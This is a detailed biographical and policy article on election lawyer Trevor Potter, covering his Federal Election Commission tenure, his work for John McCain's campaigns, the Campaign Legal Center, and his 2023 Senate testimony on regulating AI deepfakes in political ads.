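# Trevor Potter: election lawyer, Federal Election Commission chairman and founder of the Campaign Legal Center

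## How the Federal Election Commission works and what Potter did there, 1991 to 1995

Trevor Potter is an American election lawyer and a Republican. From 1991 to 1995 he served on the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers and enforces federal campaign finance law, and he chaired it in 1994. He was later general counsel to John McCain's presidential campaigns and founded the Campaign Legal Center, which works for stricter enforcement of election law. He also appeared on television as the comedian Stephen Colbert's campaign finance lawyer.

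After Harvard College, Potter took a law degree at the University of Virginia. He was a Justice Department attorney from 1982 to 1984 and then assistant general counsel at the Federal Communications Commission until 1985. By the time he was appointed to the FEC, he was a partner in a Washington law firm and specialised in campaign and election law, according to the FEC's official biography, *Trevor Potter*. The Senate confirmed him in November 1991.

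### Six members, four votes

The FEC has six commissioners, no more than three of whom may belong to the same party. The president nominates them, usually on the advice of party leaders in Congress, and the Senate confirms them. Four must agree before the agency can take any substantive step, such as adopting a regulation, opening an investigation or issuing an advisory opinion, which is its formal answer to someone who asks whether a planned activity is legal. When three Republicans and three Democrats are in office, a party-line vote ties three to three and the agency cannot act. The quorum is also four, so the commission cannot take official action with fewer members in office.

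The commissioners elect their own chairman, and the post changes hands often. Potter was chairman for one year and, like his colleagues, had one vote. Most of the work described below was therefore done by the commission as a group rather than by Potter alone.

An enforcement case usually starts with a complaint, although the FEC can also open one itself. Staff lawyers review the evidence and recommend whether there is "reason to believe" that someone broke the law. If four commissioners agree, an investigation begins. Afterwards the lawyers make a second recommendation, on whether there is "probable cause" to believe that a violation occurred, and the commissioners vote again. The agency then tries to negotiate a settlement, called a conciliation agreement, in which the accused party accepts a civil penalty. Some cases settle earlier, before the probable cause vote. The FEC cannot penalise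 anyone without their consent, as Potter and Ravel (2021) explained in a letter to congressional leaders. If the accused party refuses to settle, the agency has to sue and convince a federal judge. (Ann Ravel, Potter's co-author, is a Democrat who also chaired the FEC.)

### Ranking the cases

Potter headed the commission's regulations task force in 1992 and became vice chairman in 1993. The agency was badly behind by then. Political committees had spent $2 billion in the 1992 election cycle, $500 million more than in the previous presidential cycle, and the number of people and groups facing FEC cases had tripled since 1988. On 1 December 1993 the commission had 448 open cases involving about 2,300 respondents, according to the FEC's *Annual Report 1993* (1994).

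As one remedy, Potter, who also chaired the commission's finance committee, asked a Senate committee in April 1993 for an extra $2.6 million, which would bring the budget to $23.6 million. He told the senators that "there is no point in keeping campaign finance laws on the books" if the agency could not enforce them on time. Congress appropriated $23,564,000 but did not fund a government-wide pay adjustment, and the agency lost the equivalent of almost 19 positions by covering it.

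The other remedy was to pursue fewer cases. In May 1993 the commission began to rank them by formal criteria: whether the violation was deliberate, how much it seemed to affect the election, how much money it involved, how old it was, and whether that area of law needed special attention. Managers then worked out how many cases the staff could handle at once and aimed to finish the important ones within an election cycle. On 9 December 1993 the commissioners voted to drop 137 cases, along with nine referrals from the staff who review campaign reports. Some were minor, and the rest concerned activity from before the 1990 election cycle. As a result, some probable violators paid no penalty. Scott Thomas, the chairman that year, defended the decision by saying that other law enforcement agencies also choose which cases to prosecute.

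The general counsel's office had been developing the system for some time, and Thomas announced it. Potter was vice chairman when it began and chairman in its first full year.

Civil penalties that year came to a record $1,692,854, according to the FEC's *Annual Report 1994* (1995). Nearly a third came from the brokerage firm Prudential Securities, which paid $550,000, then the largest penalty in the agency's history. Between 1986 and 1993 the firm's officers and employees had raised nearly $250,000 for candidates, partly by holding fundraisers in company board rooms and having clerical staff prepare the materials during working hours. Corporations may not contribute to federal candidates, and the FEC treated this help as an in-kind contribution. It also found the violation "knowing and willful", because the firm had paid a $7,000 penalty in a similar matter in 1987 and some of the same people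 were involved.

Even without the Prudential penalty, penalties exceeded the 1993 total by $546,755. The ranking system probably explains part of the increase, but the commission had also decided to bargain harder over penalties, and the annual figures don't show how much each contributed.

The commission also finished every audit of the 1992 presidential campaigns within two years of the election, which it had last done in 1981. The audits mattered because presidential candidates could take public money. Twelve primary candidates had received $43.4 million in federal matching funds, and the party conventions and general election nominees had received another $133 million. The FEC attributed the faster work to simpler rules, streamlined procedures and more staff. Under one new procedure, auditors checked a sample of a campaign's contributions, used it to estimate how much illegal money the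 campaign had accepted in total, and asked the campaign to pay that amount to the Treasury. Several campaigns objected that the method inflated the estimates, and the FEC replied that accountants used the same technique widely. The presidential audits left little time for other audits, and in 1994 the staff completed only four audits of House campaigns.

### The Hawaii contributions

In 1994 the FEC focused on three kinds of violation: contributions from foreign nationals, individual donations above the $25,000 annual limit, and failure to report large last-minute contributions within 48 hours. In July Potter and Danny McDonald, the vice chairman, asked the heads of both national parties in a letter to warn donors about the annual limit. In August Potter held a press conference to announce the end of a major investigation into foreign money.

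The investigation had found more than $300,000 in illegal contributions to over 140 state and local campaigns in Hawaii over four election cycles. Most federal campaign finance rules apply only to federal elections, but the ban on foreign money also covers state and local races, so the FEC had jurisdiction.

Most of the donors were US companies with Japanese owners. Such a company could break the law by donating its foreign parent's money or by letting foreign nationals help decide who received a donation. In a related case, the US subsidiary of a foreign corporation had tried to keep foreign nationals out of the decision. Its five directors, four of them Japanese citizens, set up a "contribution committee" whose only member was the fifth director, an American. The FEC concluded that the Japanese directors were still too involved, because they had taken part in forming the committee, funding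 it and choosing its member. The company and its Japanese directors agreed to pay $57,000 over contributions of $12,500.

In the main Hawaii case, 26 contributors paid $162,225 in penalties. The annual report counts each penalty in the year of the settlement, so some of this amount may belong to earlier years' totals. The FEC sent letters of admonishment to the campaigns that had received the contributions and still existed, and required them to refund or otherwise dispose of the contributions. Potter said at the press conference that foreign businesses in particular did not know the law well enough, and the FEC sent more than 18,000 copies of a new brochure to diplomats, foreign manufacturers and lobbyists registered as foreign agents.

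### FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund

While the FEC was working through its backlog, a court ruled that the commission's membership was unconstitutional. The FEC had sued the political fund of the National Rifle Association (NRA) for accepting corporate money from the association, and had won in the district court. On appeal, the NRA challenged the make-up of the commission. The Federal Election Campaign Act, the 1971 law that limits money in federal elections and requires its disclosure, then gave the commission two non-voting members besides the six voting ones. The non-voting members were the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House of Representatives, who both worked for Congress.

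On 22 October 1993 the federal appeals court in Washington held that having two congressional officials on the FEC violated the separation of powers, because Congress may not place its own agents on a body that exercises executive power. The FEC argued that the two officials only supplied information and advice. The judges answered that advice implies influence and that the officials' "mere presence" might affect how the others voted. They rejected the NRA's broader claim that an independent agency may not enforce the law at all, and they declined to decide whether the three-per-party cap improperly limits the president's choice of nominees. Because the rest of the statute could stand without the two congressional seats, the FEC could continue operating once it had removed them.

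On 26 October the commissioners voted to re-form as a body of six. On 2 November they decided to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, and two days later they ratified their existing regulations and forms and confirmed their advisory opinions. On 9 November they decided how to handle audits and open cases, depending on how far each case had got. If an investigation was under way, they would vote again on whether there was reason to believe a violation had occurred. If it was complete, they would ratify the earlier finding. If they had already found probable cause, they would vote on that question again, and if they were negotiating a settlement, they would also vote again on the latest proposed terms.

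Much of the resulting work fell in Potter's year as chairman. Staff had to review every open case in light of the ruling and return many to their early stages, which the FEC said effectively halted progress on them. Respondents also argued in court that their cases should end because an unconstitutional commission had started them. More than ten such disputes were in litigation during 1994, and two judges of the same district court disagreed. One held in February that the new votes had cured the problem. The other dismissed a case in October, holding that later votes could not validate a case begun by an improperly constituted agency.

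On 5 December 1994 the Supreme Court dismissed the FEC's petition, by seven votes to one, without deciding the constitutional question. The law on presidential public funding expressly allowed the FEC to petition the Court on its own, but the Federal Election Campaign Act allowed it only to "appeal" civil actions, and the justices read the difference as deliberate. In cases under that act the FEC needed authorisation from the Solicitor General, the government's lawyer before the Court. He had authorised the petition, but long after the 90-day deadline. The appeals court's ruling therefore stood. In February 1995 the commission asked Congress for the power to petition the Court on its own in such cases.

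### Personal use of campaign money

The last major rule of Potter's term concerned candidates who spent donations on themselves. The law had long prohibited this, but it exempted many members of Congress until January 1993. Once Congress extended the ban to everyone, the commission expected more questions about what counted as personal and began to write a definition. It took public comments twice and held a hearing in January 1994. It approved the text that December and gave final approval, with a published explanation, on 2 February 1995.

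Under the commission's "irrespective test", an expense is personal if it would exist even without the candidate's campaign or duties in office (FEC 1995). The mortgage on a candidate's home is personal, even if the campaign uses some of the rooms, because the candidate would owe it anyway. A campaign may rent office space in a building the candidate owns, provided it pays no more than the market rate.

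The commissioners could not agree whether a candidate may draw a salary from campaign funds. Three thought a candidate should be able to, because incumbents collect a public salary throughout the campaign while challengers often have to give up their pay. The other three thought that the FEC had no authority to make such an exception and that candidates would use it as a loophole. The final rule did not address the question.

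Potter later linked the rule to Mike Pence, the future vice president, who ran for Congress in 1990. Pence's campaign records showed that he had used donations to pay his mortgage, his personal credit card bill, groceries, golf tournament fees and his wife's car payments. Potter recalled that "it was a landmark issue", according to *Washington Post Quotes Trevor Potter on Campaign Finance Rules*, a summary of a newspaper article by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale. In the same article, unnamed experts called the rule a direct result of Pence's spending, which was legal at the time. The FEC's 1994 explanation mentions only the change in the law. Both accounts may be right if cases like Pence's created pressure for the rule and the end of the exemption gave the FEC an occasion to write it.

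### Resignation and later views of the agency

On 18 August 1995 Potter announced that he was leaving to teach American law and comparative political science at Oxford University. McDonald, by then chairman, praised his "energy and determination" in the FEC's newsletter (1995).

Potter criticized the agency much more harshly after he left than he had in office. In 2002 he advised Project FEC, whose report proposed replacing the commission. In 2021 he and Ravel supported the For the People Act, which would have cut the number of commissioners to five, with no more than two from any party, to prevent tied votes. The president would have chosen a chair with broad powers to manage the agency. The bill would also have reversed the default in enforcement, so that a staff recommendation to investigate would take effect unless a majority of commissioners voted it down. The bill did not become law.

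Potter and Ravel argued that the even split had worked for about thirty years and then failed. Potter recalled that the commission deadlocked on an enforcement matter only once in his four years. But it split three to three on other business, including the salary question and, in 1994, whether some 45,000 people who paid dues to the American Medical Association counted as "members" to whom the association could send candidate endorsements. The association sued, but a judge dismissed the case without answering the question, partly because a divided commission posed no threat of enforcement.

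According to the letter, the decline began in the mid-2000s, when congressional opponents of campaign finance regulation began to choose commissioners who shared their views. That date is slightly at odds with the 2002 report, since some reformers evidently thought the FEC was beyond repair well before the deadlocks multiplied. An adviser to a report need not endorse all its conclusions, however.

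Deadlocks became more frequent, though far more cases involved a tied vote than ended because of one. Ravel's office found that tied votes rose from 2.9% of substantive votes in closed enforcement cases in 2006 to more than 30% in 2016. Over the same decade, the share of cases that ended because of a tie rose from zero to 12.5%. The FEC told Congress that 50.6% of the enforcement matters it had considered since 2012 involved at least one tie.

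Defenders of the even split point out that the FEC regulates the people who compete for power. If one party could control the agency, it could investigate its opponents, and even honest enforcement would look partisan. A penalty that needs votes from both parties is harder to dismiss as politically motivated. Defenders see many tied votes as real disagreements about how far the law reaches, and they think the government should leave political speech alone in such cases. They also doubt that a five-member commission would stay balanced, since a president could fill the independent seat with an ally.

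Potter and Ravel answered that no party could act alone under the bill, because any major decision would need a vote from an independent or from the other party. They added that Republican commissioners had voted to dismiss complaints against Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. They argued that tied votes protected everyone from enforcement, rather than protecting one party from the other. This is a strong reply to the claim that the present structure produces even-handed enforcement, but a much weaker one to the worry about an independent who is friendly to one party.

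That worry became more concrete in early 2025, when President Donald Trump moved to fire Ellen Weintraub, the Democrat who then chaired the commission. In *Trump Illegally Attempts to Fire Federal Election Commission Chair Ellen Weintraub*, Potter argued that Congress had deliberately given the president no power to remove commissioners because the FEC regulates the president's own campaigns. He added that Trump could lawfully have nominated successors, since one seat was vacant and several commissioners were serving on expired terms.

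Two Republican commissioners also resigned, and by the spring of 2025 the FEC had lost its quorum. A third Republican left five months later. That left two Democrats, who could keep publishing campaign finance reports but could not open an investigation or approve a penalty. Pending enforcement cases rose from 154 to 307 in a year, according to a CBS News count cited in *Former Republican FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees* (Greenwood, 2026). About a third of the backlog was close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties by December 2026.

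Trump nominated two Republicans, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in February 2026. In the Campaign Legal Center's *CLC’s Trevor Potter Urges Senate to Safeguard FEC Independence*, Potter asked the Senate to reject anyone who would not commit to protecting the agency's independence, even if the FEC stayed inactive through the midterm elections. He had in mind a 2025 executive order in which Trump claimed authority over how independent agencies interpret the law. In November, a group of Republican former commissioners instead urged the Senate's Republican leader to confirm both nominees before Democrats took over the chamber in January. They still defended the FEC's bipartisan structure, but wrote that it protects no one without a quorum.

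As of 7 December 2026, the FEC still had no quorum, 19 months after losing it. The Senate was due to vote on Stow and Woodson that evening (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). Their confirmation would give the commission exactly four members, two from each party. Every substantive action takes four votes, so any one member could block it.

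## Private practice and John McCain's presidential campaigns

After Oxford, Potter returned to legal practice and became a nonresident senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation. Brookings published three books on campaign finance that he produced with the political scientists Anthony Corrado and Thomas Mann, among others. *Campaign Finance Reform: A Sourcebook* came out in 1997. *Inside the Campaign Finance Battle* (2003) collected court testimony about the McCain-Feingold law, and *The New Campaign Finance Sourcebook* followed in 2005. Potter also wrote a guide to the rules on lobbying and gifts, first published in 2008.

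Potter was at some point a partner at Wiley Rein & Fielding, according to a career profile on The Org. He joined Caplin & Drysdale in 2000 and began leading its political law practice in 2001, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups. If those dates are right, he joined the firm in the year of John McCain's first presidential campaign and may have done some of his work for McCain before the move.

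Caplin & Drysdale's political law practice helps clients set up political committees, register lobbyists and work out whether they may offer an official a gift, a trip or a job. It also represents them in investigations and audits. Potter's clients have included corporations, trade associations, nonprofit organisations and internet companies, according to a biography published by the Senate Rules Committee.

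### The New York ballot in 2000

John McCain, a Republican senator from Arizona, made Potter general counsel of his presidential campaigns in 2000 and 2008. Potter had been deputy general counsel to George H. W. Bush's campaign in 1988. A campaign's general counsel helps it comply with election law. The campaign must qualify for the ballot under each state's rules, check its contributions and return any that are too large or come from a forbidden source, and report its donors and spending to the FEC. If the candidate wants public money, the campaign must also meet the conditions for receiving it.

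Ballot access was a serious problem for McCain in 2000, when he ran against George W. Bush for the Republican nomination. New York had the strictest rules in the country, according to Salon's *The Empire backs down* (2000). Candidates had to collect signatures separately in each congressional district, and until 1996 no Republican presidential primary had been contested in all of them. McCain's volunteers began collecting on 30 November 1999 and gathered enough signatures for nearly every district. The state party, whose leaders supported Bush, then challenged the signatures and got McCain removed from the ballot in almost half the state. In one Brooklyn district he fell one signature short, and two of the rejected signers there were registered Republicans whose addresses campaign workers had written down incorrectly.

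McCain sued in federal court that December with his New York chairman, Guy Molinari, and the activist Larry Rockefeller (Harpaz, 1999, *McCain sues to get on New York ballot*). Judge Edward Korman sharply criticised the party's rules and indicated that he might put McCain on the ballot himself. After McCain won the New Hampshire primary, the dispute became an embarrassment for Bush. On 3 February 2000 Governor George Pataki, a Bush supporter, called for McCain to be on the ballot, and the party began to settle.

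The next day Korman struck down two state rules, according to Ballot Access News (2000). One required signers in unincorporated areas to give their town instead of their village. The other required anyone circulating a petition for a district candidate to live in that district. McCain, Alan Keyes and Steve Forbes all appeared on the ballot statewide. In May the State Senate approved a plan to end the district-by-district petitions, according to Gotham Gazette's *In The News* (2000).

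It is unclear how much Potter contributed to the case. The Brennan Center's *Presidential Campaign 2000 Media Advisory* (2000) lists Burt Neuborne and Richard Emery as the lead lawyers for the oral argument, and another lawyer, Craig Turk, spoke for McCain during the settlement talks. A general counsel would normally have a say in a case this important, but others deserve most of the credit for winning it.

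### The matching-funds dispute of 2008

Potter's role in the main legal dispute of McCain's second campaign, over public money for the primaries, is much clearer because he signed the letters. The government matches up to $250 of each person's contributions to a candidate who has raised more than $5,000 in each of at least 20 states, as Baker (2008) explained in *Commission approves McCain withdrawal from Matching Payment Program*. In return, the candidate accepts a spending limit and an FEC audit.

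On 28 August 2007, when McCain's campaign was struggling, the FEC found him eligible and certified a first payment of $100,000. On 19 December it certified another $5,812,197.35. The Treasury would normally have paid in early January, but the fund was so short that no candidate was paid until mid-February. By then McCain was the likely nominee and no longer wanted the money. The programme would have limited his spending to $54 million through the end of August, according to Talking Points Memo's *McCain's FEC Problem*. He had already spent $49 million, according to a broadcast quoted in Media Matters' *What you've been missing*.

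A bank loan complicated McCain's exit from the public funding programme. On 14 November 2007 the campaign had opened a $3 million line of credit with Fidelity & Trust Bank in Maryland, and on 17 December it added another $1 million. In a 2003 advisory opinion for Richard Gephardt, a Democratic presidential candidate, the FEC had said that a candidate could leave the programme if he had not received public money or pledged it as security for a private loan.

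The loan agreement was meant to reassure the bank without breaking the second condition. It excluded McCain's existing certifications from the collateral but included what FEC lawyers later called an "in-out-in" provision. If McCain left the programme by the end of December and then lost New Hampshire by more than 10 percentage points, he would have to stay in the race, reapply for matching funds within 30 days and pledge those new funds to the bank. The December amendment replaced New Hampshire with the first primary or caucus after he withdrew from the programme.

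According to *John McCain 2008, Inc* (Duncan, Hughey and colleagues, 2008), a memorandum from the FEC's general counsel's office, two former FEC commissioners negotiated the loan on opposite sides. They were evidently Potter, for the campaign, and Scott Thomas, the FEC's chairman in 1993. Thomas's law firm represented the bank, and he signed its letter defending the loan.

McCain announced his withdrawal in a letter dated 6 February 2008. On 19 February the FEC's Republican chairman, David Mason, replied that he would treat the letter as a request. He wrote that the FEC had needed four votes to certify McCain and would need four to undo the certification. The FEC had no quorum at the time, so the request had to wait. Mason also asked the campaign to explain several passages in the loan agreement. Potter responded publicly that McCain had already left and the FEC could not stop him, according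 to CBS News' *Loan Could Hamper McCain's Fundraising*.

In a letter to Mason on 25 February, Potter argued that candidates had a constitutional right to withdraw from public funding because the Supreme Court had upheld it as a voluntary system. He wrote that neither the statute nor the regulations required a vote on withdrawal, and that the FEC could not create such a requirement through an advisory opinion. Without a quorum, he added, the FEC could not even decide whether a vote was necessary. He also enclosed a letter about the loan, in which the bank said it had never held a security interest in any certification.

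The Democratic National Committee had by then filed a complaint arguing that McCain could not release himself from the agreement and that he had used the promise of public money to secure the loan. The December amendment gave critics an argument because it excluded only certifications "now held" by the campaign, and the FEC certified the $5.8 million two days later. In *What a Tangled Web We Weave*, former FEC chairman Brad Smith (2008) reported that a law professor he consulted kept to his original opinion but agreed that the new wording made McCain's case "a bit tougher".

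The FEC regained a quorum that summer, and its lawyers gave the commissioners three options. They could hold that a certified candidate may never withdraw, may withdraw until he receives public money, or may withdraw until he receives or pledges it. The strictest reading had support in the statute, which applies the spending limit to any candidate who is "eligible" for payments and has no provision for withdrawal. Eligibility can also help a candidate get on some state ballots and into debates, so a candidate could collect those benefits and then withdraw. Duncan and colleagues called this reading "more than plausible", but recommended the third option, largely because the FEC had already let Elizabeth Dole and Howard Dean withdraw.

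They rejected Potter's claim that the withdrawal was automatic, because the FEC had voted on both earlier requests. They agreed with him about the loan. In their view, a pledge had to name public money unambiguously as collateral and give the lender quick access to it, and McCain's loan did neither. The "in-out-in" provision concerned a second certification that never happened. Payments under the first certification counted as "related rights", which the agreement excluded from the collateral.

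The memorandum conceded that the "in-out-in" provision had induced the bank to lend, so the Democrats were right that the prospect of public money had helped McCain borrow. But the bank could not have claimed the matching funds he had already qualified for, and a legal test based on what a lender was thinking would be hard to apply.

On 21 August the commissioners approved the withdrawal. In a letter to Potter, McGahn (2008), who had succeeded Mason as chairman, wrote that the FEC was treating McCain's letter as a request and that granting it required "the exercise of the discretion of the Commission". The decision freed McCain from the spending limit and the mandatory audit, and the Treasury never paid him any matching funds. Potter had secured the withdrawal, although the commission did not accept his position on the procedure. He had also taken a considerable risk for his client, because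 the period covered by the limit had only ten days left and, if the commissioners had refused, they could have treated any spending above $54 million as a violation.

### What McCain-Feingold changed

Between the two campaigns, Congress passed the Bipartisan Campaign Reform Act of 2002, known as McCain-Feingold after McCain and Russ Feingold, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin. It mainly targeted soft money, which parties raised outside the federal limits. Before the law, an individual could give a national party up to $20,000 a year for federal elections, but corporations, unions and wealthy donors could give it unlimited sums for other purposes. The parties spent this money on state campaigns and used it to cover part of the cost of activities that also helped federal candidates, such as voter drives. By the 1990s they were also using it for television ads that praised or attacked federal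 candidates without telling viewers how to vote. In the 2000 election cycle, the two parties raised about half a billion dollars in soft money.

McCain-Feingold barred national parties from raising or spending soft money. It also stopped corporations and unions from paying for broadcast ads that named a federal candidate in the 30 days before a primary or the 60 days before a general election. Candidates had to say in their own television and radio ads that they approved the message, a requirement known as "stand by your ad". In exchange, the law doubled the amount an individual could give a candidate to $2,000 per election and tied it to inflation.

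Accounts of Potter's part in writing the law differ. The Campaign Legal Center calls him "an adviser to the drafters", while a profile on Bill Moyers's website describes him as "instrumental in drafting" it. The Center's wording is safer to rely on, since his own organisation has no reason to understate his role. Potter credited McCain with getting the law through Congress. When McCain died in 2018, Potter said that without him comprehensive reform "never would have passed" (Caplin & Drysdale, *Trevor Potter Remembers Senator John McCain*, 2018).

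The Supreme Court upheld most of the law in 2003 but has since struck down several parts. In *Citizens United* in 2010, it struck down the ban on corporate and union ads. It also struck down a provision that raised contribution limits for the opponents of self-financed candidates, and another that restricted how campaigns could repay a candidate's personal loans after an election. The soft-money ban for national parties remains, although in 2014 Congress let them accept larger contributions for conventions, buildings and legal costs. The "stand by your ad" rule and the disclosure requirements for pre-election ads also remain.

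### The 2026 ruling on party spending

A national party may spend money in cooperation with its candidates, for example by consulting a campaign about the content and timing of an ad. Congress limited this spending in 1974, long before McCain-Feingold. In 2026 the limit for a Senate race ranged from $130,600 to $4,071,800, depending on the state. The Supreme Court ended the limits on 30 June in *National Republican Senatorial Committee et al. v. Federal Election Commission et al* (2026), a 6–3 decision that overruled a 2001 precedent.

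In the older decision, the Court had accepted that the limits stopped donors from evading the cap on contributions to candidates. Without them, a donor who had already given a candidate the maximum could give a much larger sum to the party, which could spend it on that candidate's campaign. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that the government may restrict campaign money only to prevent an exchange of money for official acts, or the appearance of one. He reasoned that money passing through a party carries less of that risk because the party decides how to use it. If a donor directs the money to a particular candidate, the law already counts it towards the donor's limit for that candidate, and disclosure rules help investigators find such cases. Kavanaugh added that most states largely allow coordinated party spending and that no evidence of corruption through such spending had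 emerged in those states.

The Trump administration had declined to defend the limits, so the Court appointed a lawyer to do so, and the Democratic Party's national committees joined him. The Campaign Legal Center and Feingold also filed briefs supporting the limits, according to the FEC's summary of the case. The appointed lawyer argued that a donor may expect the party to help a certain candidate without telling it to, and that even explicit arrangements are almost impossible to prove. The majority answered that an expectation is not corruption and that weak enforcement does not justify limits on speech.

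In *What the SCOTUS campaign finance ruling means, according to an expert* (Al-Waheidi, 2026), an NPR interview, Potter called large gifts through parties "an obvious way around" the contribution limits. The Supreme Court majority had observed that parties had lost power to outside groups since 2001. Potter replied that the Court had created this imbalance by allowing those groups to spend without limit. He also doubted that disclosure could do what the majority expected, because the public can see a donor's gift to a party but not a private conversation in which a candidate asks for it. "I don't think there's a way to practically disclose those backroom deals," he said.

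Potter's point about disclosure is hard to answer, because a report of a contribution shows the amount and the recipient but not what anyone promised. This also weakens the majority's evidence from the states, because if such deals are hard to detect, the absence of proven cases is little evidence of how common they are. But Potter's argument does not show that they are common, and the majority put the burden of proof on the government. The majority's alternative was "vigilant enforcement" of the existing rules, but the FEC still had no quorum on the day of the decision. The law allows private lawsuits in some cases where the FEC fails to act, though a plaintiff would have the same difficulty proving what a donor and a candidate had agreed.

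## Founding the Campaign Legal Center and its work since 2002

Potter founded the Campaign Legal Center in January 2002, two months before McCain-Feingold became law. Opponents were certain to challenge the law in court, and the FEC still had to write the rules for applying it. The Center's job was to argue for strict enforcement both in court and before the FEC. It began as a team of three, incubated by the University of Utah, and received financial support from the Pew Charitable Trusts. It was originally called the Campaign and Media Legal Center because it also dealt with election rules for broadcasters.

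In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Trevor Potter* (2023), Potter called himself the Center's "founder and president" and mentioned no co-founder. Senator Amy Klobuchar, who chaired the hearing, also introduced him as the founder (Senate Committee on Rules and Administration, *AI and the Future of Our Elections*, 2023, transcript). Potter was president by 2011 and still held the post in September 2026. For much of that time he also practised law at Caplin & Drysdale.

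### McConnell v. FEC

The Center's first large task was to help defend McCain-Feingold. Mitch McConnell, a Republican senator from Kentucky, sued to overturn the law, as did the National Rifle Association, the American Civil Liberties Union, the main federation of labour unions, the Republican National Committee and the California Democratic Party. The courts combined their cases as *McConnell v. FEC*. Government lawyers and the law's sponsors in Congress led the defence, so the Center deserves only part of the credit for the result.

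The challengers' first main argument was that Congress could limit gifts to candidates to prevent corruption, but that soft money went to parties instead. Their second was that the restrictions on pre-election ads covered too much speech. Under earlier rulings, the government had regulated outside groups' ads only if they used words such as "vote for" or "defeat", but the new restrictions did not depend on such wording.

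In December 2003 the Supreme Court upheld both parts of the law by five votes to four. The majority found that the national parties had sold donors access to federal officeholders, and that large gifts to a party could therefore corrupt the officeholders who belonged to it. It also held that the Constitution did not require the "vote for" test for advertising, because advertisers could easily avoid the listed words and most of the ads in question were plainly meant to influence elections. The Court struck down two smaller provisions, including a ban on political contributions by minors.

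The Court later undid part of this victory. Sandra Day O'Connor, who had been in the majority, retired in 2006, and the Court became more sceptical of campaign finance limits. In 2007 it narrowed the advertising restrictions, which the Center had defended in a brief. The Center also filed a brief on the losing side of the 2008 case on self-financed candidates. *Citizens United* later overruled the part of *McConnell* that dealt with corporate ads. The Center still relies on the soft-money rules.

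### Voting rights, redistricting and ethics

In its early years the Center worked mostly on campaign finance. In 2004 it joined FEC complaints against Swift Boat Veterans for Truth, which attacked the Democratic presidential candidate John Kerry, and America Coming Together, which opposed George W. Bush. It later criticised John Edwards, a Democrat, for using charities he had founded to stay in the public eye before another presidential campaign. In 2010 it asked the tax authorities to investigate a group linked to the Republican strategist Karl Rove.

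The Center then took on redistricting and voting cases, with mixed results. In *Gill v. Whitford* it represented Wisconsin voters who said that Republican legislators had drawn the state assembly's districts to lock in their majority. Paul Smith, one of the Center's lawyers, argued the case before the Supreme Court in October 2017. The justices sent it back to the lower court the next year because the voters had not shown that the map harmed them in their own districts. In 2019, the Court ruled in other cases that federal courts could not decide claims of partisan gerrymandering.

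The Center also represented Native American voters who challenged North Dakota's voter identification law before the 2018 election, but the law stayed in force. In 2020 the Center sued several states that rejected postal ballots when the signature did not seem to match the one on file. New York settled and agreed to change its process. On 8 December 2026 another Center lawyer, Danielle Lang, is due to argue before the Supreme Court in *RNC v. Mi Familia Vota*, which concerns federal protections for people registering to vote.

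The Center had revenue of $13.9 million in 2024. Its work now also covers government ethics, and some of its cases involve rules that date from Potter's time at the FEC. In 2021, for example, it filed a complaint about how Senator Ted Cruz's staff had promoted his book. It also sued the FEC that year for declining to investigate whether Donald Trump's campaign had coordinated with a super PAC, a committee that may raise unlimited money because it spends independently of candidates.

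### Potter's testimony on AI in election ads

On 27 September 2023 Potter testified before the Senate Rules Committee about deepfakes, which are realistic images, recordings or videos of things people never said or did. He gave three examples from that year's campaigns. A super PAC had used AI to imitate the voice of a candidate it opposed, reading words the candidate had posted on social media. A presidential campaign had published fake images of Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former government scientist. An anonymous video released shortly before Chicago's mayoral election had used a candidate's likeness and an imitation of his voice to suggest that he was untroubled by police killings. Viewers watched it thousands of times before it was taken down.

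The Chicago video was more deceptive than the super PAC's ad. The super PAC faked the voice but not the words and publicly acknowledged using AI, whereas the words in the Chicago video were invented and its source was hidden. Potter conceded that nobody could be certain how such ads would affect an election.

Federal law already banned some of this conduct, but the ban had large gaps. A candidate, or a candidate's employee or agent, may not fraudulently claim to speak for another candidate or party "on a matter which is damaging" to them. The provision does not cover independent super PACs, foreign governments or anonymous individuals, nor does it cover fakes that do not damage their subject. A separate provision forbids anyone from pretending to raise money for a candidate. The FEC had been asking Congress since 2004 to extend the first ban to everyone and to remove the word "damaging".

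Potter made three proposals:

- The FEC should state in a regulation that its existing power over fraudulent misrepresentation covers AI, as the advocacy group Public Citizen had asked it to do. Congress should then widen the law along the lines the FEC had requested.
- Congress should ban the use of AI to deceive voters or disrupt the running of elections, for example by giving false voting dates.
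- Congress should require a disclaimer on ads that use AI in a material way. The disclaimer might simply say that AI had been used, or explain what it had altered or imitated.

He also suggested criminal penalties and a right for candidates to sue, because the FEC's procedure was too slow to stop a fake in the last days of a campaign.

The FEC had deadlocked over Public Citizen's petition that summer. Potter told Senator Jeff Merkley that a candidate who fabricated an opponent's image and statement would break current law, but that reading was open to question. The law prohibits pretending to speak *for* an opponent. If a fake ad carries its real sponsor's name, the sponsor can argue that the ad deceived viewers about what the opponent said but didn't claim to speak on the opponent's behalf.

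### The free-speech objections

Ari Cohn, a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, told the committee that the First Amendment protects even false political speech. Any restriction would have to serve a compelling government interest, be narrowly drawn and be the least restrictive option available. He doubted that a law aimed at AI could meet that test, because it would not cover conventional editing, which campaigns had used for years to deceive voters. He cited a 2012 ad by Mitt Romney's campaign that cut lines from a speech by Barack Obama, and a Biden campaign ad accused of doing much the same to Trump. He thought that better-informed voters and quick rebuttals were safer remedies.

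Potter replied that those ads were legitimate because Obama and Trump had said the words. He said a candidate may quote an opponent selectively or describe their position unfairly, because that is the candidate's own speech, but nobody has a First Amendment right to invent a statement and attribute it to someone else. He also argued that voters have a constitutional interest in knowing who is speaking to them, which the Supreme Court had recognised when it upheld disclosure rules. Rebuttal would often fail, he said, because a candidate who denied making a recorded remark would be asking voters to disbelieve what they had seen and heard.

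Potter's distinction is clear, but it does not depend on AI. An actor's imitation or a skilled edit can also invent a statement. Potter admitted this in his written testimony, but answered that AI makes such fakes far easier to produce. That is a good reason to act, but it does not explain why the law should treat the same lie differently depending on the software used. His proposal to widen the existing misrepresentation law avoids this problem because that law applies to any method. Cohn's objection applies more strongly to the separate ban on deceptive AI.

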